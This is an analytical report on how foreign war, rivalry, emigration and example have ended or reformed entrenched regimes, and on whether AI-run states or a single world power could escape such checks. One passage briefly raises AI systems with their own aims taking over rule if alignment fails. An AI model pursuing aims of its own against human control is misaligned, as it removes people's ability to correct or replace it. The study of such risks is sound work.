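# Foreign rivals, world government and the limits on entrenched regimes

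## What an external check is, and the argument to be tested

External checks on political regimes are processes that start outside a state and end, reform or limit the regime that rules it. The clearest example is defeat in war, which ended Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich after twelve years. Other checks work without a battle. When an American fleet reached Japan in 1853, the country was rather isolated and had almost completely suppressed the use of guns. The Japanese government then began to rearm, presumably because it feared the well-equipped foreigners. Both cases appear in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on the website of the research organisation Forethought about whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years.

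Historians and political scientists study such pressures as ordinary causes of political change. Two writers asked what would happen if the pressures stopped. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on the blog Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state lasts only if it manages succession well, but that as long as freer states exist beside it, it has to expose its future leaders to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously behind. He concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, raised a similar worry through a different argument in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He listed the ways in which other states limit the damage when one state goes wrong, and warned that none of these checks would operate if a single bad power ruled everywhere.

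### Regimes and entrenchment

A regime is the group that rules a state, together with the rules by which it holds power and passes it on. It can outlive any one leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, give the example of Nicaragua, where people usually call the Somoza family's whole rule one regime and the Sandinista government that followed another, although no democracy came between them. The rules that matter are often unwritten. If a constitution promises elections but a few officers choose the president, the officers' practice defines the regime.

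Scholars disagree about how much the rules must change before a new regime begins, which affects how many regimes foreigners are counted as ending. Geddes and her co-authors treat Iran under the Pahlavi shahs, from 1925 to 1979, as one regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) splits the same years at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. Under the second coding, outsiders ended one Iranian regime in this period that the first coding does not count, and perhaps two, since the importance of the CIA's role in the coup is still disputed. Worldwide, for the countries and years that both data sets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes.

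A regime is entrenched when the people it rules can no longer remove or reform it by any means, including voting, protest, armed revolt or a coup from within. Its rulers may still change course. Entrenchment is hard to observe because a regime that falls to a revolt was not entrenched, while one that survives may never have faced a serious attempt to remove it. To avoid circular reasoning, one has to judge entrenchment beforehand by asking whether opponents can organise, whether officers can plot undetected, and who chooses the next leader.

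A check is external if it starts outside the state. Djuve and colleagues write of "outside forces" that terminate regimes, but they include popular protest and military coups, which are internal checks because they start inside the state, though outside the ruling group. Mixed cases are common, and a coup with foreign backing, like Iran's in 1953, is partly internal and partly external.

### Four outcomes that look alike

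A regime can survive the fall of its leader. The extremists who assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat hoped to end the secular regime he led, but Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same group went on ruling by the same basic rules. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought a change of regime, and that using the fall of leaders to measure the fall of regimes underestimates the stability of autocracies by about half. In Venezuela, Delcy Rodríguez, who was vice president in July 2025, is now interim president, according to Global Voices' *Warning Signals* (2026). That change of leader leaves open whether the rules have changed too.

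The fall of a regime does not necessarily bring freedom. More than half of the autocratic breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy. In Iran, protests drove out the Shah in 1979, and clerics built a new autocracy. In Tunisia, protests drove out Zine Ben Ali in 2011, and officers and civilians who had served him helped move the country towards democracy.

A regime may also reform and survive. Nikita Khrushchev dismantled much of Stalin's system after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party kept power for decades more. But if rulers substantially change how leaders gain and keep power, Djuve and colleagues count the old regime as having ended. Smaller changes, such as lowering the voting age from 20 to 18, do not qualify. They find that these "incumbent-guided" transformations, along with coups, are the most common ways regimes have ended since 1789.

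Finally, a state may disappear, and its regime with it. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed it. Such conquest ends an entrenched regime, but it is odd to call it a safeguard for the people who lived under that regime.

Foreigners can bring about any of the four. A foreign power does not check a regime just by killing or capturing its ruler, and a power that destroys the regime may replace it with an equally entrenched one.

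### Bostrom's list of protective mechanisms

Bostrom imagines a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, and names five things that might then happen. Each would require something different from the outside world.

Competitors might overtake the failing state. For this to check the rulers, at least one other country has to do better, in wealth or in arms, and the rulers have to lose something they care about by falling behind. Rulers who are content with a poor country can ignore a richer neighbour as long as it leaves them alone.

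Other states might invade or intervene. This demands the most of outsiders, who must be strong enough to win and willing to make the sacrifices required, and the least of the population, since it can work even if the population is unable to help.

Some of the people might emigrate, but they need a border they can cross and a country that will admit them. Their departure limits the regime only if the rulers need the labour, skills or money they take with them.

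Foreign science and technology might filter in. This requires people abroad to keep inventing and trade, travel or imitation to carry the results across the border, but it doesn't require any foreign government to wish the regime harm. Yet imports can serve the rulers just as well. Venezuela has bought cameras, networks, identity systems and command centres from Chinese firms over two decades, according to an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study reported by Global Voices. The country's digital identity card, which the government links to social benefits, had 21.8 million registered users in January 2023, roughly three-quarters of the population.

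More flourishing societies might serve as a model for reform or revolution. This requires only that a better society exists and that news of it gets into the country. The mechanism plays a large part in Caplan's history of totalitarianism. As 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his account, new leaders loosened the system after a dictator died or stepped down because they knew how far it lagged behind freer countries.

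The list describes remedies for failure, but an entrenched regime need not fail. The political scientist Jennifer Lind has written a book about "smart authoritarianism", a strategy of keeping political control while limiting the economic damage from repression. Her main case is China. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, she recalls that a decade ago many observers thought the country was capable only of copying. If a regime carries out this strategy successfully, competition and example become much weaker checks on it, and emigration probably slows.

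Only invasion works without help from anyone inside the country. A foreign example has to inspire somebody who can act on it, such as a rebel or a reforming minister, and foreign technology has to reach people who can use it. If the regime has left its subjects no way to act, these milder checks can work only by frightening or persuading the rulers.

### The argument in five premises

The argument tested here is that outside limits will matter more as AI advances, and that a single world power would remove them.

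1. Outside forces have ended or reformed many entrenched regimes.
2. Those forces need at least one independent rival that can act against the regime or outperform it.
3. AI could close the internal routes by which regimes change: revolt, coup and succession.
4. Outside forces would then be the main remaining limit on an entrenched regime.
5. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, has no outside.

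If all five hold, a bad regime that came to control a singleton would face no force able to remove it.

Premise 3 starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers must fire on crowds, guards must stay at their posts and officials must carry out orders, and any of them may refuse or change sides. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could take over all of this work. *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes rebellions that succeed because the army or security forces join them or stand aside from rebellions that overpower a state whose forces stay loyal. A regime that ran its critical functions on obedient AI systems would have no such supporters to lose, and if those systems were strong enough, the population could not overpower them either. Succession would also matter less, since medicine might halt ageing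 and an AI system that carries out a ruler's aims need not age. Governments have begun to take early steps. Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that Russia's cameras, facial recognition and biometric databases are merging into one system, and that a pensioner from Astrakhan whom the authorities identified from surveillance footage got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings.

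### What would weaken each premise

The historical claim in premise 1 would be weaker if most of the regimes that outsiders ended could still have been removed from within, or if outsiders had mostly replaced one entrenched regime with another. Geddes and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for the second possibility. They find that dictatorships that end by force or in violence are less likely to give way to democracy, and infer that foreign military intervention may help end repressive dictatorships without contributing to democratization.

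Evidence against premise 2 would be cases in which entrenched rulers gave way to an outside influence with no rival state behind it, such as a foreign religion or a movement of exiles. Reforms by rulers who faced no serious competitor would not refute the premise, since it concerns only pressure from abroad, but they would make rivals matter less. The premise also does not imply that a rival is sufficient, so Lind's account of China is compatible with it, though that account gives reason to doubt that competition alone will make entrenched rulers give way.

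Most of the current research bears on premise 3, and much of it is sceptical. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that surveillance does not replace coercion, and the men who carry out coercion can shirk, defect or disobey. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, find inherent weaknesses in a technology that many people expect to make repression cheaper, faster and more precise. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, reject the assumption that AI simply favours autocracies. Gunitsky adds that automation makes a ruler depend on a few engineers instead of many officials. These engineers decide which threats the system flags, and the ruler cannot judge their work. The Kremlin seems to have understood how hard such people are to replace. When IT specialists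 began to leave Russia in 2022, it offered tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

On the other side, Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that AI tools can now merge records once held in separate systems, which lets illiberal leaders find and punish at scale the officials they consider disloyal. Gunitsky describes a similar system that China has already tried, called Zero Trust, which compared records from over 150 state databases and identified 8,700 officials suspected of nepotism or embezzling public money. In 2019 local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

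That retreat is good evidence about states that still run on human officials, but much weaker evidence about AGI, which by definition could do the work of officials, enforcers and engineers. With AGI, the main doubt is whether anyone can build AI systems that reliably pursue a ruler's aims. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this problem as unsolved but probably solvable with enough time and effort. It also warns that if developers keep building more capable systems without solving it, the likely alternative is rule by AI systems with aims of their own, which would hardly restore the old internal routes.

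It is also unclear how much the loss of succession would matter. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, still unpublished when *AGI and Lock-in* cited it, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They could both be right if most dictators lose power before old age ends their rule, while the few totalitarian rulers secure enough to die in office are the ones whose deaths bring change.

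Premise 4 would weaken if some internal limit, such as Gunitsky's engineers, survived automation. It would also weaken if the milder outside checks depended so heavily on people inside the state that they failed when the internal routes closed, leaving little besides war and the rulers' fears. A newer kind of outside leverage might partly make up for that loss. Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the two most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, which then shut off the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. A regime that had handed its administration to such models would have given a foreign government a way to shut that administration down.

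Premise 5 is close to true by definition, so evidence can only help settle whether a real power could ever fit the definition. Bostrom notes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach. He also allows that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself to replace the missing neighbours, though a bad one would have strong reasons not to. The premise does not imply that a world of several powers is safe. Caplan also worries about a world in which every government is totalitarian, where each regime would still have foreign rivals but its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

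## Defeat in war and regimes imposed from outside

Foreign force can end a regime in two ways. A victor may impose regime change, replacing the regime itself and not only its leader. Or a regime may survive losing a war, then fall to a revolt or coup at home. The difference matters for entrenched regimes because the second way requires people who are still able to revolt or stage a coup.

### How often foreign force ends regimes

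Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, record how autocratic regimes lost power between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as ended if an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, if force removes it and a different regime follows, or if the ruling group markedly changes the rules for choosing leaders and policies. Foreign invasion is one kind of force they record, alongside coups, popular uprisings and insurgencies. They classify years of foreign occupation separately, as neither autocracy nor democracy. Their data start too late to include the defeats of Germany and Japan in 1945. They also leave out Grenada, where American troops overthrew a military government in 1983, because they include only countries with more than a million people.

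Djuve and colleagues sort regime endings since 1789 into thirteen types. Two of the types are foreign: defeat in a war between states and any other foreign intervention. Coders choose the process that mattered most and can list others in a separate variable. In *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, a summary for general readers, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig attribute roughly half of all breakdowns to coups and foreign interventions combined, and only 5% to popular revolts.

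That summary does not separate foreign causes from coups, but the ranking of the ways regimes ended in their working paper gives a rough figure. Lost wars rank fourth, behind military coups and two kinds of change that incumbents guide themselves. Foreign intervention ranks fifth, ahead of popular uprisings. Regimes that had not yet ended fall between lost wars and foreign interventions. There must be about 170 of them, or 9% of the total, because about 170 of the 197 states and colonies still existed in 2016. Lost wars therefore ended more than 9% of regimes, and interventions between 5% and 9%. Together they ended at least one regime in seven.

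Colonies make even this figure hard to interpret. If one empire seizes a colony from another, foreign force ends a regime that was already foreign. If an empire grants self-rule, Djuve and colleagues class the change as guided by the incumbents, even though those incumbents answered to a government overseas.

Regime breakdowns also cluster in time. About a fifth of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, and almost as many in the years directly after each world war, compared with 1% to 5% a year from 1880 to the First World War. Regimes fell to lost wars most often around the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, with smaller peaks in the 1860s and 1870s and after the First World War. Foreign force has removed regimes mostly in bursts, when great powers fought one another. A regime that took power in a quiet period could rule for a generation without much danger of being removed this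 way.

War can also lead to violent regime change from within. In *War and the Fate of Regimes*, Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992) examined every country's participation in international wars from 1816 to 1975. They found that the likelihood of such a change depended on whether the country won or lost, how heavy its losses were, and whether it had started the war or been the target. In Germany in 1918, for example, sailors mutinied, workers' and soldiers' councils spread through the cities, and the Kaiser abdicated while the Allied armies were still far from Berlin.

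Some of these cases are not evidence that external checks would work against a future AI-run regime. The Kaiser fell because sailors refused to put to sea and soldiers would not fire on the crowds. If machines had done both jobs, the victors would have had to march on Berlin themselves or leave him in place.

### Why the shares can mislead

A count of regimes gives each one the same weight, however long it lasted. *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve, 2021) gives two extreme examples from the same dataset: the Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled Japan from 1615 to 1868, and General Alberto Natusch's government in Bolivia, which lasted sixteen days in 1979. Bolivia has had 43 regime changes since 1825, so it contributes far more to the totals than a country in which one family or party stayed in power throughout.

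This matters because this section is concerned with entrenched regimes. Suppose one country has thirty coups in a century, while its neighbour has a single tyranny that an invader eventually overthrows. Foreign force then accounts for only one of the 31 endings, or about 3%, even though it ended the only entrenched regime in the sample. The useful figure would be the share of all entrenched regimes, including those that nobody removed, that outsiders removed. None of these datasets provides it, because none records which regimes were entrenched.

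Foreign involvement is also easy to miss, as in the 1953 coup in Iran. Another case is Montenegro in 1918, where an assembly at Podgorica voted to join the new Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes while Serbian and other Allied troops occupied the country. Djuve and colleagues code this primarily as a change guided by the incumbents, but note that foreign intervention is a defensible reading. Other coding schemes do not distinguish between domestic and foreign actors. The *ARTT Users Manual* (2017), a codebook for transitions from authoritarian rule, defines a regime as "overthrown" if others, domestic or foreign, take its power by force.

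Records of civil wars probably hide the most foreign influence on how regimes fall. *Civil War Termination* (2013) closely examines thirty randomly selected conflicts and finds that wars commonly ended because one side gained or lost foreign support. A coder who sees rebels enter the capital will record a loss in civil war, even if the rebels won because a foreign government armed them or because the regime's patron withdrew, as happened to some extent in Syria in 2024.

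Cases in which rulers give way to a foreign threat before any fighting are even harder to detect. If rulers rewrite the constitution under foreign pressure, the change looks like one they led. Djuve finds that changes led by incumbents have made up over half of all regime transitions since the mid-1990s, and observes that popular protest more often works by warning rulers than by toppling them. A foreign army on the border can presumably have the same effect. Nobody knows how many of these incumbent-led changes began with a foreign threat.

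The errors described so far make foreign force look weaker than it was, but the choice of targets makes it look stronger. Werner (1995), in *Absolute and limited war*, modelled which participants in wars had a new regime imposed on them. The chance depended on, among other things, who won, how much each side had suffered, how powerful the participant was compared with its opponent, and how far their systems of government differed. States weaker than their neighbours are therefore likely to be over-represented among those whose regimes outsiders replaced. Haiti had gone through a dozen coups by the time the United States occupied it in 1915, so it hardly had an entrenched regime for the occupiers to end.

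A powerful state with a secure regime therefore faces a lower risk of invasion than average. The argument about AI mostly concerns states of this kind.

### Five regimes that invaders removed

Individual cases are a better test, because we can ask whether anyone inside the country could have removed the regime instead. Nazi Germany comes closest to a clear example. In July 1944 a group of officers tried to kill Hitler and seize control of Berlin, but the regime crushed the plot within a day. It fought on until Soviet troops had taken the city. The Allies then arrested its last government and ruled the country themselves.

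Defeat ended the Nazi regime throughout Germany, but whether it also brought freedom depended on which army occupied each zone. The Americans, British and French sponsored a democracy in the western zones. In the Soviet zone, a communist party took control and held it for four decades.

In Japan the emperor kept his throne and the American occupiers governed through Japanese ministries, but the regime still changed. Under the constitution of 1947, much of which the occupiers drafted, the emperor lost all governing power and an elected parliament chose the prime minister. The reverse happened in Egypt after Sadat's assassination, when a new president governed under the old rules. Japan's earlier experience with parties and elections may be one reason the new rules lasted.

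Cambodia is the strongest case that an invasion can benefit the people who live through it. The Khmer Rouge took power in 1975, emptied the cities, abolished money and killed or starved well over a million people in less than four years. Uprisings failed, and purges destroyed the factions inside the movement that might have organised a coup. Vietnamese troops captured Phnom Penh in January 1979, and the mass killing largely stopped. Vietnam then installed another one-party regime, with former Khmer Rouge officers among its leaders, and a civil war continued into the 1990s, but Cambodians were still far better off than they had been under the Khmer Rouge.

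Idi Amin's regime in Uganda looked similar from abroad but was probably much less secure. Parts of his army had already mutinied when he sent troops into Tanzania in 1978. The Tanzanians and a force of Ugandan exiles took Kampala the following April, and Amin fled. His own officers might well have overthrown him within a few years anyway. Uganda then had several short-lived governments, a disputed election and a guerrilla war, which ended when Yoweri Museveni's rebels captured the capital in 1986.

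Saddam Hussein's regime survived its defeat in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait. Rebels then seized most of Iraq's provinces, but his loyal units put them down. He also withstood twelve years of sanctions. The invasion of 2003 removed him in about three weeks. The occupiers then disbanded the army and barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from public office. Iraq held competitive elections, but it also went through an insurgency and a sectarian civil war.

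Germany, Cambodia and Iraq all seem to have had regimes that their own people could not remove, which supports the first premise of the argument. But all five regimes had also attacked their neighbours, and four were invaded in direct response. Iraq in 2003 is a partial exception, because its wars of aggression had ended more than a decade earlier and the United States justified the invasion mainly by weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Outsiders have seldom gone to war simply because a regime was oppressing its own people. An entrenched regime that leaves its neighbours alone is therefore much less likely to be invaded, however badly it governs.

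### What comes after

Imposed regime change has a poor record of producing stable government. According to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, an article on a history website, more than 40% of the states that experience it have a civil war within ten years. Sometimes the civil war is part of the regime's removal. In Hungary in 1919, a Romanian invasion drove out Béla Kun's communist government, and his successor Miklós Horthy carried out a "White Terror" that killed roughly 5,000 people accused of communism or of sympathy with it.

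That 40% doesn't measure how much of the violence the invaders caused. Countries that are invaded tend to be unstable or at war already, and some of them would have had a civil war anyway. A fair estimate would compare them with similar countries that nobody invaded. Still, there are good reasons to expect a foreign victory to lead to instability. It destroys the army and police that had kept order, and it hands power to people who may have few supporters.

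The new regime may also depend on the troops that installed it. American and Afghan forces drove the Taliban from power in 2001, and the republic that followed collapsed within weeks in 2021, as the last American soldiers were leaving. In Panama, by contrast, the United States overthrew Manuel Noriega in 1989 and handed the presidency to Guillermo Endara. Endara already had a claim to office, since most voters appear to have chosen him in an election that Noriega had annulled that May. Panama has held competitive elections ever since.

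Much also depends on the type of regime that foreigners remove. Geddes and colleagues find that countries are less likely to become democratic after the fall of a personalist dictatorship, in which one man controls policy and appointments without a strong party or officer corps to restrain him. They give Libya under Muammar Gaddafi as an example. Such rulers also have strong reasons to fight to the end. After losing office, 69% of personalist dictators face exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of the leaders of dominant-party regimes. Only 36% of personalist dictators escape all three if democracy follows, and only 16% do if another autocracy follows.

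These odds limit what a threat can do. Geddes and colleagues suggest that an outside power might nudge a military or party regime towards democracy by cutting its aid, but that a personalist dictator would probably also need an offer of safe exile. Threatening to invade and promising to prosecute him gives him little reason to leave.

Invasion is risky for the people living under an entrenched regime, and its outcomes vary widely. The risk can be worth taking when the regime is as murderous as the Khmer Rouge. There is much less evidence that foreign force corrects ordinary dictatorships, and trying often leads to war.

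### Fewer conquests since 1945

Outright conquest used to end many regimes by ending the state. Nineteen German and Italian states disappeared from Djuve and colleagues' list of countries between 1861 and 1871, as Germany and Italy unified. Some joined by agreement, but Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel and Nassau after winning the war of 1866, and their ruling houses lost power at once.

Only three states drop out of the list after 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, and East Germany and South Yemen merged with their neighbours in 1990. The list misses some conquests. It has a single unbroken entry for Poland from 1764, although Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country by 1795, and it has no entry for Tibet, which China took over in the early 1950s. But the list would have to leave out a great many states like Tibet for the periods before and after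 1945 to look alike.

Iraq's attempt to absorb Kuwait shows how much had changed. Iraqi troops overran the country in August 1990, and Saddam Hussein declared it a province. Within seven months a coalition had expelled them and the Kuwaiti ruling family was back. The coalition could have gone on to Baghdad but chose not to, so Saddam's regime stayed in power despite its defeat.

Such restraint is normal. *Civil War Termination* notes that almost all civil wars are about who will rule the state, whereas only a small fraction of wars between states are. Governments more often fight each other over a border, a province or a policy. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 but left the Ukrainian state in place. Such conquests can be disastrous for the people in the territory, but they rarely free the rest of the losing country's population from its rulers.

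Several things probably contributed to the decline. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state's territory or independence, and states have at times enforced that rule, as in Kuwait. Nuclear weapons protect some of the regimes that rivals would most like to see gone. Occupation has also become expensive for the occupier, as the Americans learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, and the answer affects how long the decline will last. The Charter's rule, for example, could weaken quickly if the strongest states stopped observing it, because it depends on states to enforce it.

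Few people would want the age of conquest back, because its decline protects democracies from being overthrown as well as dictators. The threat is still real. In 2022 Russian troops advanced on Kyiv, apparently to replace an elected government, and failed. But the decline complicates the argument about entrenched regimes, because the most forceful external check on them had become much rarer by the end of the twentieth century, well before AI could have had any effect on it.

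### Venezuela and Iran

Removing a leader is much easier than removing a regime. A raid or an air strike can remove a leader in a night, but removing a regime requires deciding who rules next. A foreign power without troops on the ground usually has to leave that decision to people inside the country, most of whom will belong to the old regime.

In Geddes and colleagues' data, personalist dictatorships lose leaders and regimes at about the same rate, because the regime rarely outlasts the leader. Monarchs lose their thrones at a rate of about 5% a year, while monarchies end at about 2% a year. Military regimes lose their leaders in some 16% to 20% of years and collapse in about 13%. These rates exclude leaders removed by foreign invaders, so they are only indirect evidence of what an attack would do. Killing or capturing the leader will probably achieve least where a party, a family, an officer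 corps or a clergy is ready to supply a successor.

In Venezuela the presidency passed to an insider, the former vice president Delcy Rodríguez. Geddes and colleagues classify a coup as a change of leader rather than a change of regime if the successor comes from the same inner circle as the person he replaced. The same test makes sense when a foreign power forces the change. By that standard the Venezuelan regime has survived, at least for now.

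Geddes and colleagues also count a regime as ended if the rules change so much that a different group selects the major policies. Venezuela would be hard to classify if a foreign government came to dictate its oil policy or its choice of allies while the same officials kept their posts and still decided who could stand for election. For Venezuelans, the officials' continued hold on power would matter more than the foreign control of policy. Officials who obey a foreign power can be just as hard for their own people to remove, and perhaps harder if the foreign power comes to prefer them to the alternatives.

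Iran's regime is built to survive a succession. Geddes and colleagues treat the whole period since the 1979 revolution as one regime, although Ruhollah Khomeini and Ali Khamenei each served as Supreme Leader, because the clergy and the Revolutionary Guards continued to decide who could rise to the top. A foreign power doesn't change that just by killing a Supreme Leader. The Islamic Republic would end, in the sense used here, only if those two groups lost control over the choice of his successors, whether to a foreign occupier, a rebellion or a faction of their own that rewrote the rules. Bombing can weaken the two groups and might help a rebellion succeed, but it cannot control the country afterwards. If Iranians are unable to rebel, the surviving commanders and clerics will fill the vacancy themselves.

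## Reform under foreign pressure

Foreign powers seldom invade a regime that leaves them alone, but the fear that they might can change how it governs. Defensive modernization is reform that rulers carry out because they fear falling behind foreign rivals. Such rulers may build railways and arsenals, open schools, free serfs or set up new courts.

Reform under foreign pressure can end a regime by helping its opponents take power. It can also leave the rulers in office but with less control. Or it can only give the same rulers better weapons and more revenue, in which case foreign rivalry has made them harder to remove.

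### Why rulers block useful technology

Many nineteenth-century rulers tried to keep industry out, even though it would have raised output and therefore their tax revenue. The Austrian emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains such refusals by a "political replacement effect", in which new technology can make a ruler easier to overthrow. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate him once he has lost power, so he may prefer a smaller income that he expects to keep.

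They suggest three reasons why innovation might endanger him. It can enrich his rivals, as industry enriched merchants and factory owners. It can also leave him unsure where to expect trouble. A ruler with a thousand soldiers who knows that only two of his ten provinces are restless can put five hundred in each of those two. If factories change which provinces are restless, and he cannot tell which ones now are, he has to put a hundred in each of the ten. Finally, a ruler who rose to power under the old conditions may be less suited to the new ones.

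In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α, which is greater than 1. His subjects then find out how costly it would be to replace him, and decide whether to do it. Any successor would adopt the technology, so a ruler who blocks it gives them a reason to get rid of him. The number μ measures how secure a ruler is after innovating, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much more secure he would be if nothing changed. A ruler who innovates survives with probability ½ + μ, and one who blocks survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1), where neither figure can go below 0 or above 1. He innovates if

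α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

Rulers block innovation when they have an intermediate level of security: they are fairly safe if nothing changes, but could lose power if they reform. If μ is zero, the ruler has no advantage over his challengers and innovates because his subjects would otherwise probably replace him. If μ is ½ or more, he is certain to survive innovation, so he innovates for the extra revenue. Rulers are also more likely to block innovation if they have large incomes that industry would not increase, such as dues from serfs, and less likely to if their workers are educated.

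A foreign threat makes blocking a new technology riskier for a ruler, because a backward country is easier to invade. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a ruler's chance of escaping invasion rises with his country's output relative to the invader's. If the threat is serious enough that he might be conquered even if he innovates, innovating multiplies his chance of escape by α, and the left side of the condition gains a second factor of α. Some rulers who would otherwise block the technology will therefore adopt it.

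Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical interpretations "necessarily speculative", and their theory is hard to refute. They class the nineteenth-century United States as having weak elites and Britain and Germany as having secure ones, and all three industrialized. Without an independent measure of how secure each elite was, one could fit almost any country's record to the model. They acknowledge that researchers need to develop such measures.

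### A worked example

A simplified example, not from Acemoglu and Robinson, shows how a ruler's choice depends on his security at home. Suppose a ruler who blocks reform has power worth 100 to him if his state escapes defeat, and nothing otherwise. Reform would raise the value of power to 120 and protect him from defeat, but it carries a 40% risk that opponents at home replace him. Reform is therefore worth 60% of 120, or 72.

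If the risk of defeat is 5%, blocking reform is worth 95 to the ruler, so he blocks it. If a hostile fleet raises the risk to 50%, blocking is worth only 50, so he reforms. He switches to reform once the risk passes 28%.

Now suppose AI-backed control cuts the risk of replacement from 40% to 5%. Reform is then worth 114, more than blocking would be worth even if there were no foreign threats.

| Risk of defeat if he blocks | Risk of replacement if he reforms | Value of blocking | Value of reform | Choice |
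|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 95 | 72 | Block |
| 50% | 40% | 50 | 72 | Reform |
| 0% | 5% | 100 | 114 | Reform |

In the second row, foreign pressure leads the ruler to accept a 40% chance of losing power at home. In the third row, he modernizes for his own benefit and will almost certainly keep power. Foreign rivals might still make him modernize faster, but this would hardly endanger his rule.

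The fall from 40% to 5% is an assumption, and how realistic it is may depend on the three dangers of innovation. If the state owned the AI systems that did most of the work, the economy could grow without creating a wealthy class outside the regime. Surveillance could show the ruler where opposition was forming. But a ruler who was good at managing a party or an army might be bad at managing AI systems or the engineers he relied on to run them.

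The example also assumes that reform removes the danger of defeat immediately, but reform takes years. If a reforming state still had a 30% chance of defeat, reform would be worth only about 50, no better than blocking in the second row. A threat that is too strong or too close may therefore give rulers little reason to reform.

### Japan and Qing China

Japan is the best-known case of successful defensive modernization. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) compares it with China under the Qing dynasty. Before 1868 the Tokugawa shogun, Japan's most powerful lord, directly ruled only 15% of the country. About 260 other lords governed the rest, with their own soldiers, taxes and laws, and Japan had no central army or treasury. After the American fleet arrived in 1853, the shogun's government started to build a modern navy and later approved a railway.

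In 1868 four of the domains defeated the shogun in a civil war and continued much the same programme. They turned the domains into prefectures and disarmed the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. Between 1871 and 1873 the new government introduced a national currency, a land tax, public schools and universal conscription. Some of the uprisings against these policies involved as many as 100,000 farmers. The government put down the revolts and often executed their leaders, but it also cut the land tax from 3% to 2.5% of the land's value and compulsory schooling from eight years to three.

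China already had the central bureaucracy that Japan lacked, yet it reformed much less. From 1861 the Self-Strengthening Movement built arsenals, shipyards and foreign-language schools but left the country's institutions mostly unchanged. Conservative officials called the reformers traitors. In 1877 the authorities dismantled China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line, after local unrest.

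China's Qing court announced reforms as extensive as Japan's only after Japan had defeated China in 1895 and eight foreign powers had invaded the north in 1900. By then China was far behind Japan in industry. Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce estimates of industrial output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Japan's output rose from 7 in 1860 to 20 in 1913, while China's fell from 4 to 3.

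Koyama and his co-authors explain the difference mainly by the size of the two countries and the directions from which foreigners threatened them. China had long faced its main danger in the north, where the court had concentrated officials and soldiers. By the 1850s British and French forces were attacking from the sea while Russia pressed from inland. Russia took 600,000 square kilometres in 1858, and in 1874 senior officials argued over whether to defend the land frontier or the coast first.

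Their model represents a country as a line that enemies can attack from either end. A government is strongest at its base and weaker further away. If a short country faces threats at both ends, it does best to pool its resources under one government, which is then strong enough everywhere to impose reform. A long country cannot easily defend both ends from one base, so it has reason to hand power to regional authorities. Large areas in the middle remain thinly governed. The country's rulers must build up local administration before they can reform, and will do so only if they expect a large benefit.

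In a numerical illustration, Koyama and his co-authors give Japan a length of 2 and China a length of 18. With these values, the Japanese government should reform even if it is sure the benefits will be small, while the right choice for China depends on how likely its officials think a large success is. This would help explain why Japan's leaders argued mostly about the speed and method of reform, while China's disagreed about whether they needed it at all. But being small did not guarantee success, since Korea and Vietnam were smaller than Japan and lost their independence.

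China's size had probably weakened its government before the Western powers arrived. Sng and Moriguchi argue in *Asia's Little Divergence* that the ruler of a large country cannot watch his officials closely, so they can exploit taxpayers. To protect taxpayers, he keeps taxes low and the government small. If AI made it easy to monitor officials across a whole continent, large states might lose this handicap and be able to impose reform as readily as Japan did.

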